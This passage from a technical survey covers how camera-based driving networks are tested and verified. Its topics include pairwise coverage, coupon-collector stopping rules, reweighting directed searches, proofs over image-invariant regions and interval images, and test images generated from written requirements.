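| 8 | night | rain | 10 m | dark |
| 9 | night | fog | 30 m | pale |

Every pair of values from different columns appears in some row, but most combinations of three values do not. A network that misses pedestrians only when they wear dark clothes on foggy nights would therefore pass all nine tests.

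Ten parameters form 45 pairs. If each parameter has four values, each pair has 16 value combinations, so there are 720 combinations to cover. One test sets all ten parameters and covers 45 combinations, one for each pair, so covering all 720 takes at least 720/45 = 16 tests.

Sixteen tests are too few. They would have to cover each pair of values exactly once, so no two tests could agree on more than one parameter. Each value of a parameter would appear in four tests, so 24 pairs of tests would agree on that parameter, and ten parameters would require 240 different pairs. But 16 tests form only 120 pairs, which is enough for at most five parameters.

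Twenty-eight tests are enough. With each parameter's values numbered from 1 to 4, 16 tests can cover all pairs of values for five parameters. In these tests, each of the other five parameters copies the value of a different one of the first five, its partner. The only missing pairs are then those in which partners have different values. There are 12 ordered pairs of different values, so 12 more tests cover them, each setting the first five parameters to one value and their partners to the other. The smallest possible set therefore has between 17 and 28 tests.

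There are 120 ways to choose three parameters and 64 value combinations for each choice, which makes 7,680 triples. Each test covers 120 of them, which gives a lower bound of 64 tests. In fact at least 68 are needed, because the tests that share one value of the first parameter must cover all pairs of the other nine, and that takes at least 17 tests for each of the four values. A set of 28 pairwise tests covers at most 44% of the triples.

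### Do network faults depend on few parameters?

The case for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues cite case studies, including some of spacecraft and medical software, in which many errors came from one parameter or from two together. This fits the way people write programs. If a faulty branch runs whenever it is both raining and dark, any test with both conditions will reach it, whatever the other parameters are.

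A network has no such branches. Rain, darkness and dark clothing all change the same pixels, and each may bring the network a little closer to missing the pedestrian. The fatal crash that Rueß and Burton cite involved four conditions. With ten four-valued parameters, 28 pairwise tests cover at most 11% of all combinations of four values.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues looked for evidence that the experience with software carries over to neural networks. They took photographs from a public driving challenge, changed properties such as contrast and rotation, and gave the changed images to three steering networks. For each photograph, they first discarded every change that by itself altered the steering angle by more than a threshold. They then generated pairwise combinations of the remaining changes. For one photograph, 29 of the 121 combinations produced inconsistent steering in the network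 Autumn, and 95 did in Chauffeur.

Changes that were harmless one at a time thus caused errors together, which is a good reason to test combinations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues claim only "initial support" for their hypothesis that a few factors are enough to cause a failure. Each of their tests sets a value for every kind of change, so one cannot tell from the counts whether an error took two changes or more.

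### Pedestrian test sets at Bosch

Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch used combinatorial testing to plan image sets for pedestrian detection. In their main example, a child crosses the road in front of a car at a junction with traffic lights. Ten parameters describe the scene, including the time of day, haze, the state of the street, and the contrast between the pedestrian and the background. Their values can be combined in 11,520 ways. A rule that wet or icy streets always have reflections removes 2,304 of these combinations, leaving 9,216.

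The open-source tool PICT covered all 321 permitted pairs of values with 21 tests. At least 20 were necessary, because the state of the street has five values and the time of day has four, and each of their 20 combinations needs its own test. Covering all triples took 73 tests, and covering all combinations of eight values took 4,393, almost half of the full number.

Gladisch and colleagues also drew scenes at random to imitate data collection without a plan. Twenty-one random scenes missed about 28 pairs, 50 missed about three, and 100 usually missed none but sometimes missed one or two. Random collection therefore needed about five times as many scenes for the same coverage, even for this small model.

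With this method, testers can build on scenes they already have. Eight existing scenes covered 175 of the 321 pairs, and 15 new ones covered the rest. In a larger model of roads and lanes, with 1.8 trillion possible configurations, 420 tests covered all pairs. When Gladisch and colleagues added road friction as a parameter and set it to normal in all the old tests, they needed only 63 more tests.

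They then measured the coverage of Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, by recording which of 34 labels, such as "person" or "tunnel", appeared in each image. The training images covered 89.8% of the possible pairs of present and absent labels, and the validation images covered 82.9%. How meaningful such a figure is depends on which parameters, in this case labels, are listed. It is useful to know that the validation images had no tunnels. But the largest gaps in the training images came from three labels that never varied, including the one for the camera car itself, and filling those gaps would hardly improve a test of pedestrian detection.

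The study measured the tests' coverage, not how many network faults they find, and 21 tests are too few to establish a low failure rate.

### Requiring several images for a combination

A pair such as "night and rain" needs more than one image. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) lets testers require more images where they matter. Experts give each value of each parameter a weight. For any *k* parameters, the number of test images showing each combination of values must be at least the product of those values' weights.

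If *c* is a combination of *k* values, *w*(*c*) the number of images it requires and *m*(*c*) the number in the test set, the *k-projection coverage* is

$$\mathrm{cov}_k = \frac{\sum_c \min\big(m(c),\, w(c)\big)}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

where *c* runs over every combination that can occur. Suppose day has a weight of 1, night 3, dry weather 1 and rain 2. The tester then needs one image of a dry day, two of a rainy day, three of a dry night and six of a rainy night. A set with ten dry days, one dry night, one rainy night and no rainy days has a coverage of 3/12, or 25%. Nine of its ten dry-day images add nothing.

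For 20 parameters with three values each, and all weights equal to 1, covering every full combination takes 3²⁰ images, or about 3.5 billion. There are only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples to cover. (Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 triples, apparently because they count nine value combinations instead of 27 for each group of three parameters.) With *n* parameters, at most *a* values for each and a largest weight of *b*, full *k*-projection coverage never needs more than

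$$\binom{n}{k}\, a^k\, b^k$$

images. For a fixed *k*, this grows as a power of *n* and not exponentially.

Calculating the coverage of an existing set of scenes is fast if all combinations are possible. Rules such as "no second lane on a one-lane road" make it harder, because a program must check whether any permitted scene contains each combination. This is a *satisfiability* problem, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. Cheng and colleagues show that calculating coverage of full combinations is harder still, because the program must count all permitted scenes instead of finding just one.

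Choosing new scenes is also difficult. For *k* = 1 without rules, a simple procedure finds the smallest possible set of new scenes by filling each one with values that still have too few images. For *k* = 3, even deciding whether one new scene can raise the coverage by a given amount is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability, a standard hard problem in logic. A scene that adds a new triple for every three parameters must avoid every triple already in the test set, so the proof treats those triples as forbidden. A fast method of finding such a scene would then also solve satisfiability quickly.

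Cheng and colleagues use an optimisation program that picks one scene at a time. In a small example with six parameters, they started with five images and reached full pair coverage after rendering six more. Experts still set the weights by judgement, and the method does not derive them from a permitted failure rate.

### Collecting scenario types until no new ones appear

Combinatorial tests can cover only the parameters and values on the tester's list. To find what the list is missing, testers can record real traffic until new types of scenario stop appearing. Estimating how long this will take is a version of the *coupon collector's problem*, the problem of working out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of picture cards if each packet contains one random card.

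Suppose there are *n* equally frequent types and the collector already has *i* of them. The next draw is new with probability (*n* − *i*)/*n*, so the next new type takes *n*/(*n* − *i*) draws on average. Adding these up gives

$$E = n\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For 100 types, this is about 519 draws. The first 50 types take only about 69, and the last one takes 100 by itself.

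Scenario types are not equally frequent. If type *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the average is

$$E = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - e^{-p_i x}\right)\right) dx$$

and the rarest types largely determine it. A type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 draws on average, however common the others are. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 29,956 draws.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, built a stopping rule on this model at the Technical University of Munich:

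1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types, such as "lane change" and "emergency braking", and count each type.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen yet, and choose a frequency for it.
3. Simulate the collection many times, and find the number of scenarios *S* by which 95% of the simulated collections are complete.
4. Stop if the real recordings contain more than *S* scenarios and the imaginary type has not turned up.

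They tried the rule on four distributions of scenario types. They based one, with six types of city scenario, on American driving data and invented the other three. The table compares two of their results with the number of draws that gives a 95% chance of seeing the imaginary type alone:

| Frequency of the imaginary type | Imaginary type alone | City, 6 known types | City, 30 known types (invented) |
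|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,063 | 46,007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 29,988 | 47,876 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 299,330 | 299,600 |

The number of known types hardly matters unless some of them are as rare as the imaginary one. The first two figures for the invented city are so high because it includes types as rare as 1 in 10,000, and the simulation runs until these appear again, even though the tester has already seen them. The simpler calculation in the second column is enough to decide whether one more type exists.

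Missing types can also be rare individually but common together. A thousand types that each have a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would make up 1% of traffic. To guard against this, a tester can finish the list and then record 2,995 new scenarios. If the list already covers everything in them, the tester can be 95% confident that the missing types together account for less than 0.1% of scenarios.

These figures are valid only for independent samples of the traffic that the vehicle will meet. Hauer and colleagues warn that more recordings from flat country are unlikely to reveal scenarios found in the mountains. They also have no method for choosing the frequency of the imaginary type. Even with a complete list of types, testers must still decide how many scenes of each type to test.

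### Coverage does not give a failure rate

Coverage measures which parts of the parameter space the tests have reached, so a tester may reach full coverage and still not know how often the vehicle will crash. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that current practice therefore has no sound stopping rule. They think the decision to stop should depend on how much risk remains and how much the assessors are willing to accept.

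They also doubt that finding more faults always makes a vehicle much safer. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a thousand such faults would prevent only as many failures as repairing one that appears every five years.

Their main proposal is to estimate the probability of failure for a scenario drawn at random from the operational design domain, where each scenario is as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in real use. Testers can draw scenarios from that distribution directly, or test each class separately and weight the results by frequency, as in the pedestrian example with unlit roads. They can include any other evidence about the system through *conservative Bayesian inference*, which combines partial prior knowledge with the test results to reach the most pessimistic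 conclusion consistent with both. All of these methods depend on knowing how often each scenario occurs, which changes with new roads and roadworks.

Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing to compare random driving with running the same number of tests on each scenario type. In an invented example that uses their model, there are 100 scenario types and 1,000 tests. The system fails in a tenth of the scenes of one type and nowhere else, and engineers repair the fault completely if a test reveals it.

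| Share of traffic with the faulty type | Failure rate before testing | Chance of finding the fault: 1,000 random scenes | 10 scenes of each type | 500 random scenes and 5 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10% | 65% | 44% |
| 20% | 2% | almost 100% | 65% | almost 100% |

Testing equal numbers of each type works better when the fault is in the rare type and worse when it is in the common one. Equal numbers leave an average failure rate of 0.7% when the fault is in the common type, while random testing leaves only 0.01% at most when the fault is in the rare type. Dividing the tests between the two methods is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows where the fault is. The assumption that repairs are complete suits ordinary software better than a network, because retraining can introduce new errors.

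Simulation adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues suggest running comparable scenarios on the road and in the simulator, and accepting the simulator only if the two estimated failure rates are close enough at a chosen confidence level. Their example has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They allow a difference of two percentage points and require 95% confidence. The confidence is only about 83%, so the simulator fails the check.

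Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator and the road can have similar failure rates but different failures. If failures are very rare, a small road sample will probably contain none, and a poor simulator that also produces none will pass. They therefore also want evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

### Hard tests, easy tests and unfair tests

Testers could save a lot of work if a car that handles a hard scene always handled the easier versions too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) checked this on eight publicly available driving systems, four made of separate modules and four end-to-end AI systems.

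One test counts as harder than another if every safe way of driving through the harder test would also be safe in the easier one. For a car joining a main road, the test becomes harder as the approaching car gets closer or the space ahead gets shorter. All four end-to-end systems passed some tests but failed easier ones. In the scenario types where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did the same, in 3.9% of lane-change tests.

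In another case, the end-to-end system LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the junction. When Li and colleagues added another car ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference. These experiments tested whole driving systems, so some of the failures may come from the planning software rather than from misreading the images. They still show that testers cannot infer success in ordinary scenes from success in extreme ones.

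Coverage also relies on a car behaving consistently within a manoeuvre. If the car overtakes successfully, testers may assume it would also succeed when starting from any point in the manoeuvre. Li and colleagues argue that current systems generally do not guarantee this, so each starting point may need its own test. They recommend designing driving systems to be consistent in both respects, which would make a small number of tests more informative.

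The number of failures can also be misleading. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 collisions produced by a search tool. The analysis attributed 151 of them to other vehicles. Another tool found 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but they came from only four distinct situations, with irrelevant vehicles added or moved. Counting all 52 as separate faults would overstate what the search had found.

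Other tests are too easy. Suppose two cars approach a merging point at the same constant speed and collide only if their distances from it differ by no more than ten metres. If the car under test starts 50 metres away and the other starts at a random distance of up to 100 metres, a car that ignores other traffic will pass 80% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore recommend tests that the car can pass safely, but only by changing its speed.

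### Even coverage and directed search

Combinatorial tests spread scenes over the parameter space without using results from the system. A directed search, such as falsification, uses those results and usually finds more failures in the same number of tests, but it covers the space less evenly.

In *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Birkemeyer and Schaefer tried to combine the two approaches. They made 62 versions of an adaptive cruise control, each with one artificial fault, and measured how many of the faults each test set exposed. Pairwise and random sets of 80 scenarios had similar median results, but the pairwise results were more consistent.

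With only seven scenarios per set, random values from continuous ranges exposed more faults than fixed classes defined by experts. Birkemeyer and Schaefer improved the results further by redrawing the values until the scene contained traffic that activated the cruise control. Artificial faults in a cruise control are unlike the errors of a camera-based network, so the comparison may turn out differently for such networks.

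To estimate a failure rate from the results of a directed search, testers have to reweight them, which is called *importance sampling*. If *p*(*x*) is the frequency of scene *x* in traffic, *q*(*x*) the frequency with which the search chooses it, and *F*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *n* tests is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose pedestrians in dark clothes on unlit, rainy roads make up 0.1% of encounters, but a search runs 1,000 of its 2,000 tests on them and finds 200 failures. The other 1,000 tests cover all other encounters and produce one failure. The raw failure rate is about 10%. Reweighting multiplies each failure by its group's share of encounters divided by its share of tests. Each of the 200 failures then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the single other failure counts as 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The reweighted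 estimate is (0.4 + 1.998)/2,000, or about 0.12%.

That single failure accounts for 83% of the estimate. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.02%, and with two such failures it would have been 0.22%. So a search can find hundreds of failures and still give a poor estimate of the overall rate, because it leaves too few tests for common scenes.

Li and colleagues also describe *subset simulation*, which splits a rare event into more frequent steps. If one run in ten comes within ten metres of an obstacle, a tenth of those come within five metres, and a tenth of those end in a collision, the collision rate is 1 in 1,000. Estimating the rate for each step takes far fewer runs than estimating the collision rate directly. But the method works well only if near misses help the search find collisions, and the tests in the emergency-braking study produced no near misses.

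Reweighting also requires *q*(*x*), which is hard to calculate for a search that keeps changing its strategy. If the search never tries some kind of scene, *q*(*x*) is zero for those scenes and reweighting cannot account for the failures in them. Testers can avoid this by drawing a fixed share of the test scenes at random from the traffic distribution.

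## Proofs that cover every image a scene can produce

A sample of scenes always leaves others untested, and a network may fail in any of them. For a limited scene, engineers can instead try to prove that the network meets its requirement on every image the camera could take there. The brightness classifier's images were easy to specify because they were all slight variants of one photograph, but specifying every image a car's camera might take along a street is much harder.

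### Why a bend in the road has no pixel formula

A verification program needs a mathematical description of the inputs to consider. The description is easy to write when each input has a meaning. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network's inputs include the position of an intruding aircraft, so "the intruder is less than 500 metres away" would be a simple inequality. Researchers have proved several safety properties of that network.

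*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) gives the requirement that if the road bends strongly to the right, the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left. Nobody can write "the road bends strongly to the right" as inequalities on pixel values, because any one pixel may show asphalt, a lorry or sky, and the bend is a relation between thousands of pixels. Dropping the condition so that the verifier considers every pixel array doesn't help, because it then finds violations on images without any texture, which experts reject as unrealistic.

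The paper works around this by learning the missing description. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and a small second network learns to predict the label from the numbers in one of the driving network's last layers instead of from pixels. The verifier then looks for values of these numbers at which the second network predicts a right-hand bend and the driving network steers left. If there are none, the requirement holds for every image that the second network classifies as a right-hand bend, and the verifier does not have to analyse the earlier layers.

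The verifier also needs limits on these numbers. Limits calculated from all possible pixel arrays are too wide, so the method uses the range the numbers had on the training images. A monitor in the car warns if a number leaves that range.

The method's first trial used an Audi network that computes the next point for a car to drive to, and images from a section of the German A9 motorway. The proof succeeded for "never steer far left when the road bends right", but not for "never steer straight ahead when the road bends right". For some other conditions, such as traffic in the neighbouring lane, the second network did little better than random guessing, probably because the driving network discards this information before its last layers. The proof does not cover any bend that the second network fails to detect, so the guarantee is only statistical unless that network is perfect.

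### Positions that give the same image

Another approach specifies the camera's position instead of what the image looks like. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023) use a computer model of a scene made of coloured triangles. They ask whether a drone that starts anywhere in a small cube will reach a target area without hitting anything. The cube contains infinitely many positions, but the camera can take only finitely many different images from them.

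This is because each pixel acts like a torch shining a narrow beam out of the camera. The corner of a triangle appears in the pixel whose beam hits it. When the camera moves slightly to one side, the beams move with it, but the corner stays in the same beam until the edge of the beam passes it. The renderer colours each triangle according to which pixels contain its corners, so the image stays exactly the same as long as every corner stays in its beam.

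The beams widen with distance. If the focal length is *f* pixels, a beam is *Z*/*f* metres wide at a distance of *Z* metres. The drone's camera takes images of 49 × 49 pixels and has a horizontal focal length of about 68 pixels, so a beam is 14.6 cm wide at 10 metres and 7.3 cm wide at 5 metres. Suppose the camera sees one triangle with these corners:

| Corner | Distance | Room to move left | Room to move right |
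|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 10 m | 4.0 cm | 10.6 cm |
| Lower right | 10 m | 9.0 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Top | 5 m | 5.3 cm | 2.0 cm |

The camera can move up to 4 cm left or 2 cm right before any corner changes its pixel column. Similar limits apply to movements up, down, forwards and backwards. Together, these limits enclose an *image-invariant region*, a set of camera positions from which the image is identical.

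A network always gives the same output for the same image, so a single run determines its output for the whole region. The proof then works as follows:

1. Divide the starting cube into image-invariant regions.
2. Run the network on one image from each region.
3. Move the whole region as the network commands, and check that it does not touch a triangle on the way.
4. Divide the moved region into image-invariant regions, and repeat until everything has reached the target.

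The procedure ends because the drone moves forward at every step. It does not analyse the network's internals, so a larger network slows each run but does not make the proof more complicated.

Habeeb and colleagues built this into a tool called AirVerif and tried it on a model of a quadcopter that follows a road between tree-like obstacles. The network's commands are left, straight and right. The starting cubes were usually 1 cm wide, and the target was about ten metres away. AirVerif proved two small scenes safe. The simplest, with 16 triangles, took 54 seconds, and the other took 3 minutes 42 seconds. AirVerif found a collision in seven cases, each within six minutes. In the other nine, it reached its 30-minute limit without a result.

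Complex scenes take longer because every corner can add boundaries between regions. A corner 10 metres away has about a 7% chance of producing a boundary between pixel columns that crosses the 1 cm cube, and a 9% chance of producing one between rows. A hundred such corners would divide the front of the cube into roughly 80 rectangles, and each may divide again after the next step.

A second version of the procedure groups the regions where the network gives the same command and moves them together inside the smallest convex shape that contains them. This shape can include positions the drone would never reach, so if it touches an obstacle, the tool has to trace the collision back to the starting cube to check that it is real. This version reached a result in every scene, usually within 45 minutes, but from one starting position in the most complex scene it could prove only a quarter of the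 cube safe.

A cubic metre of starting positions contains a million full cubes. At 54 seconds per cube, one computer would need about 20 months to check them all, even in the simplest scene.

Image-invariant regions also help find rare collisions. In seven cases, a search that simulated flights from random points found no collision in 30 minutes, while a search that moved whole regions found at least one every time. In two scenes with many collisions, the random search found more.

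### Interval images

Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024) later replaced exact images with bounds. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* defines an *interval image*, which gives the lowest and highest red, green and blue value that each pixel could have anywhere in a region of camera positions. They calculate it one triangle at a time, leaving out a triangle's colour wherever something nearer always hides it.

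In the paper's example, a red triangle about 10 metres away stands in front of a green one 20 metres away, against a white background. One pixel shows the red triangle from every camera position in the region, so its only possible colour is (255, 0, 0). Another pixel, at the edge of the red triangle, can be red, green or white depending on the position. Across those three colours, its red, green and blue values each range from 0 to 255, so the interval image allows that pixel all 16.8 million colours instead of three.

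These extra colours do not make a proof wrong. If the network gives the same command for every image within the bounds, it also gives that command for the images that can actually occur. But the extra colours can cause false alarms. The tool, CamVerif, uses a verifier called alpha-beta-CROWN to determine which commands the network could give for images within the bounds, then follows the path each command would produce. If a path hits an obstacle, CamVerif traces it back, divides the positions that led to it into smaller cubes, and calculates tighter bounds for each. It uses image-invariant regions only if the tighter bounds do not show whether the collision can happen.

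CamVerif proved safety in much larger scenes than AirVerif could, including a warehouse with a robot that follows a yellow line:

| Scene | Edges in the model | Distance to target | AirVerif | CamVerif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest road | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Another simple road | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | no result | 48 minutes |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | no result | 36 hours |
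| London streets | 68,400 | 10.5 m | no result | 82 hours |
| Largest scene | 95,850 | 10.5 m | no result | 76 hours |

In the scene with buildings, AirVerif spent more than nine hours finding just 22 regions of the starting cube, while CamVerif computed an interval image for the whole cube in three minutes. But bounds are not always faster. On the road with 39 edges, the bounds caused three false alarms, and CamVerif had to divide the region into 240 pieces to dismiss them. Five other cases, all with a target 25.5 metres away, remained undecided after 20 hours.

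The proofs for the two largest scenes show little about the network. CamVerif records how many of the three possible commands it could exclude at each step. In the simplest scene it excluded 24 of 36, which left a single path to check. In the London scene it excluded none of 1,209, so the proof shows that the drone cannot hit anything within 10.5 metres whatever the network does. In the largest scene it excluded only five of 1,191.

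### Including the renderer in the statement

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose a more general way to avoid describing images in pixels. They state the requirement in terms of scene parameters and make the renderer part of what the verifier has to analyse. If *S* is the set of permitted parameter settings and Φ the requirement, the statement to prove is

$$\text{for every } s \in S:\quad \Phi\big(s,\; f(R(s))\big)$$

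For example, Φ might be "if *s* includes a pedestrian in the car's lane, the network reports a pedestrian". Nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels, because *s* lists the pedestrians and *R* draws them.

They also suggest splitting the driving software into two parts. The first part, *p*, recovers the scene parameters from the image, and the requirement is that its error never exceeds a tolerance ε:

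$$\lVert s - p(R(s)) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The second part uses these parameters to decide how to drive. If the traffic rules change, engineers have to repeat only the proof for the second part.

Their experiment is much simpler than this. The images are black and white, with 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels. A white pixel is an obstacle, and the network should signal a change of direction if an obstacle is in the lower half. The only condition describing the renderer is that every pixel is 0 or 1. Because an obstacle is just a white pixel, the requirement is easy to write in pixels, so the experiment avoids the difficulty the method is meant to solve.

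It does show how a proof can be faster than testing every image. The best of four solvers (programs that search for a counterexample or prove that there is none) needed 0.04 seconds for the smallest image size, which has 512 possible images, 30 seconds for the middle size, which has 33.6 million, and 434 seconds for the largest, which has 563 trillion. (The paper gives only 19,650 for the largest size, which is the number of images with at most three white pixels, but its condition allows any number of white pixels.) A computer that tested a million images a second would finish the middle size in 34 seconds, about as fast as the solver, but would need 18 years for the largest. The other three solvers did not finish the largest size within an hour.

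### Learned scenes and learned cameras

Girard-Satabin and colleagues left the description of a realistic simulator to future work. Two papers from 2025 use renderers learned from images. Such a renderer is a long series of arithmetic operations, and a verifier can calculate bounds for each operation.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs called *Gaussian splats*. Software can fit the blobs to photographs, so the scene can be a copy of a real place. The paper's tool calculates bounds for every pixel over a range of camera positions. It can also handle camera rotations, which the tools for triangle scenes cannot.

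A small camera movement can change which blob is in front. Sorting the blobs by distance then gives loose bounds, because it may count the same blob at several places in the order. Li, Ji and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs. In a scene with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound for red in one pixel from 0.653 to 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest value in a sample of renderings was 0.574.

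The bounds are much looser in realistic scenes. For camera movements of up to 10 cm around a toy bulldozer, the calculation took 45 minutes at a resolution of 80 × 80 pixels. The average distance between a pixel's lowest and highest colour was 0.85, compared with 0.31 in the sampled renderings. For a real garden with 524,407 blobs, the average was 1.10, compared with 0.08 in the samples. The distance from black to white, the greatest possible, is about 1.73, so these bounds exclude few colours. In eight comparisons with interval images of triangle scenes, the new method was between 1.3 and 17 times as fast, but its average bounds were never tighter. These experiments only calculate bounds for images, and a safety proof would also have to show what a network does with those images.

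Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, include the controlling network in their analysis. They replace the camera with a second neural network, which turns the state of the system, such as the distance to the car in front, into a 96 × 96 pixel greyscale image. They train this second network to reproduce the parts of the camera image that influence the controller, and to make the controller respond as it would to the original.

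In one of the four tasks, a car moving at 6 to 6.4 metres per second starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stationary car. It must not hit the other car, and must end up no more than 3.5 metres behind it. The verifier starts with a small range of states, calculates bounds on the image, then on the braking command and then on the next state, and repeats this for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the robustness score. Every start in the range meets the requirement if the lower bound is at least zero, and every start violates it if the upper bound is negative. Otherwise the verifier divides the range and tries again.

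Earlier researchers used generators that also take random numbers as input, so that one state can produce several images. The verifier then has to cover all values of these numbers, which makes the bounds much wider. Geng and colleagues removed the random numbers. In the braking task, this and their other changes reduced the average distance between the bounds on the score from 1.83 to 0.48 metres.

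But the tighter bounds hold for fewer images. An image depends on the scene parameters *s* and on everything else, *u*, which random numbers can represent. Without random numbers, the generator draws exactly one image for each state, so the proof does not cover the same distance in different light or behind a car of another colour.

The proof covers only the generator's images, not the camera's. In the braking task, the car's simulated states with the generator differed from those with the camera by an average of 4.45% of their full range. The difference was below 1% in the three other tasks, which are simple control problems from a standard collection. Individual differences can exceed the average, so a car proven to meet the requirement with the generator could still violate it with the original camera. That camera was also simulated in this study, so how well the proof applies to a real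 car depends on how realistic the simulator is.

### Assumptions and scope

Habeeb and colleagues treat the drone as a point and keep its camera facing the same way even when the drone turns, and nothing else in the scene moves. They describe how to add the drone's size and orientation, but leave moving obstacles to future work. A pedestrian would add at least a position and a walking speed to the state, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of quantities. For tasks with four quantities, Geng and colleagues divide each into up to 64 slices, which gives up to 16.8 million cells. Six quantities would give up to 69 billion. They save time by dividing only the cells that need it, but in a task where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, 8.18% of the starting states were still undecided after 800 seconds.

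Calculating bounds also becomes harder as the network grows, because the bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer. Geng and colleagues' controllers have only about 37,000 weights. In the braking task, a slower verifier narrowed the gap between the bounds from 0.62 metres to 0.23, but took about 98 seconds for each range of states instead of two.

Image-invariant regions require a noiseless camera, since a real sensor can produce different images from the same position. Interval images could allow for noise by widening every interval by a few levels, if the maximum noise is known. The bounds would then be looser, so the verifier would have to divide the regions further.

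If its assumptions hold, a proof of this kind covers every image that the camera could take in the scene on the way from the permitted starting positions to the target. These are still almost none of the possible images. The drone's colour images have 7,203 values each, so about $10^{17{,}347}$ different images are possible. An interval image that leaves 100 values completely open and fixes the rest would contain more than $10^{240}$ images, which is far too many to test but only about one in $10^{17{,}106}$ of all possible images.

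Most of the images the proof doesn't cover are random noise, which a tester can ignore. But the proof also doesn't cover pictures of the same road with a van parked on it. Adding the van to the model creates a new scene, so engineers have to run the proof again.

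## What experiments with generated scenes find, and whether the results hold for real images

Experiments with generated scenes cover many more situations than these proofs, but none of them completely. Researchers generate images, run a network on them and count the errors, as Fremont and colleagues did with cars in a video game. The count is easy to obtain but hard to interpret, because a picture may not match its description, the requirement may be unreasonable, and an error on a generated image may not occur on a photograph of the same scene.

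### Images generated from written requirements

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates test images from requirements written in structured natural language, which means ordinary words in a fixed pattern. Each requirement has the form "if A, then the network shall B". For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The *precondition* A determines which images to generate. The *postcondition* B is the oracle, so nobody has to label the images. In the example, any acceleration above zero counts as a failure.

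The seven driving requirements come from Virginia's traffic code. The following-distance requirement is weaker than the law so that a network that violates it should also be breaking the law, but this does not hold at low speed. The shortest gap in the state's guidance is two seconds, which is 10 metres at 18 km/h, so a car in a slow queue can violate the requirement by accelerating 9 metres behind another car and still keep the recommended gap.

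Mozumder and colleagues first gave the precondition to Flux, a large text-to-image model, but the results did not resemble the network's training images. Some showed cars driving in the opposite direction, and the height of the camera varied. They therefore adapted Flux to each requirement:

1. Software labels every training image with terms such as "within 10 metres" or "in the same lane". The driving images came from the CARLA simulator, so the software can read these terms from a graph of the lanes and vehicles in each scene.
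2. The software selects the images that meet the precondition and trains a small add-on to Flux on them, with the precondition as the caption. For a driving requirement, this took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor.
3. The adapted generator turns the same caption and some random numbers into new images.

The random numbers determine everything the requirement leaves open, such as the colour of the car ahead or the curve of the road, so one precondition can produce a thousand different pictures. The desert-road experiment had one picture for each parameter setting.

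Mozumder and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each term in the precondition to check whether the images matched it. Across 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of the images matched. The driving images matched least often, averaging 82.3% and ranging from 65% to 97%. For the digits, two existing test generators, which cannot target a precondition, produced matching images far less often.

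The classifiers also make mistakes. The one for wavy hair had learned from photographs with wrong labels, so only 54.6% of the real photographs labelled as showing glasses and wavy hair passed the check. Mozumder and colleagues inspected ten of the rejected photographs and found four without wavy hair and one without glasses, so some rejections were correct. For the driving requirement with the lowest match, three of the four rejected images in the paper clearly meet the precondition, so the true match may be higher than 65%.

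### What caused the failures

The driving network in this study computes steering and acceleration from a camera image. Its design resembles those of the leading entries in a public CARLA competition. Mozumder and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each requirement and repeated this ten times. The network almost always met the four steering requirements, such as not steering left when a vehicle is close on the left. It failed more than 10% of the tests for each of the three requirements on acceleration and braking, so the researchers inspected 30 failing images for each.

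One of the three requirements is that the network slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network failed this requirement very often. The failing images showed a red light, but so far down the road that a driver might not brake yet. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding "within 25 metres" to the requirement.

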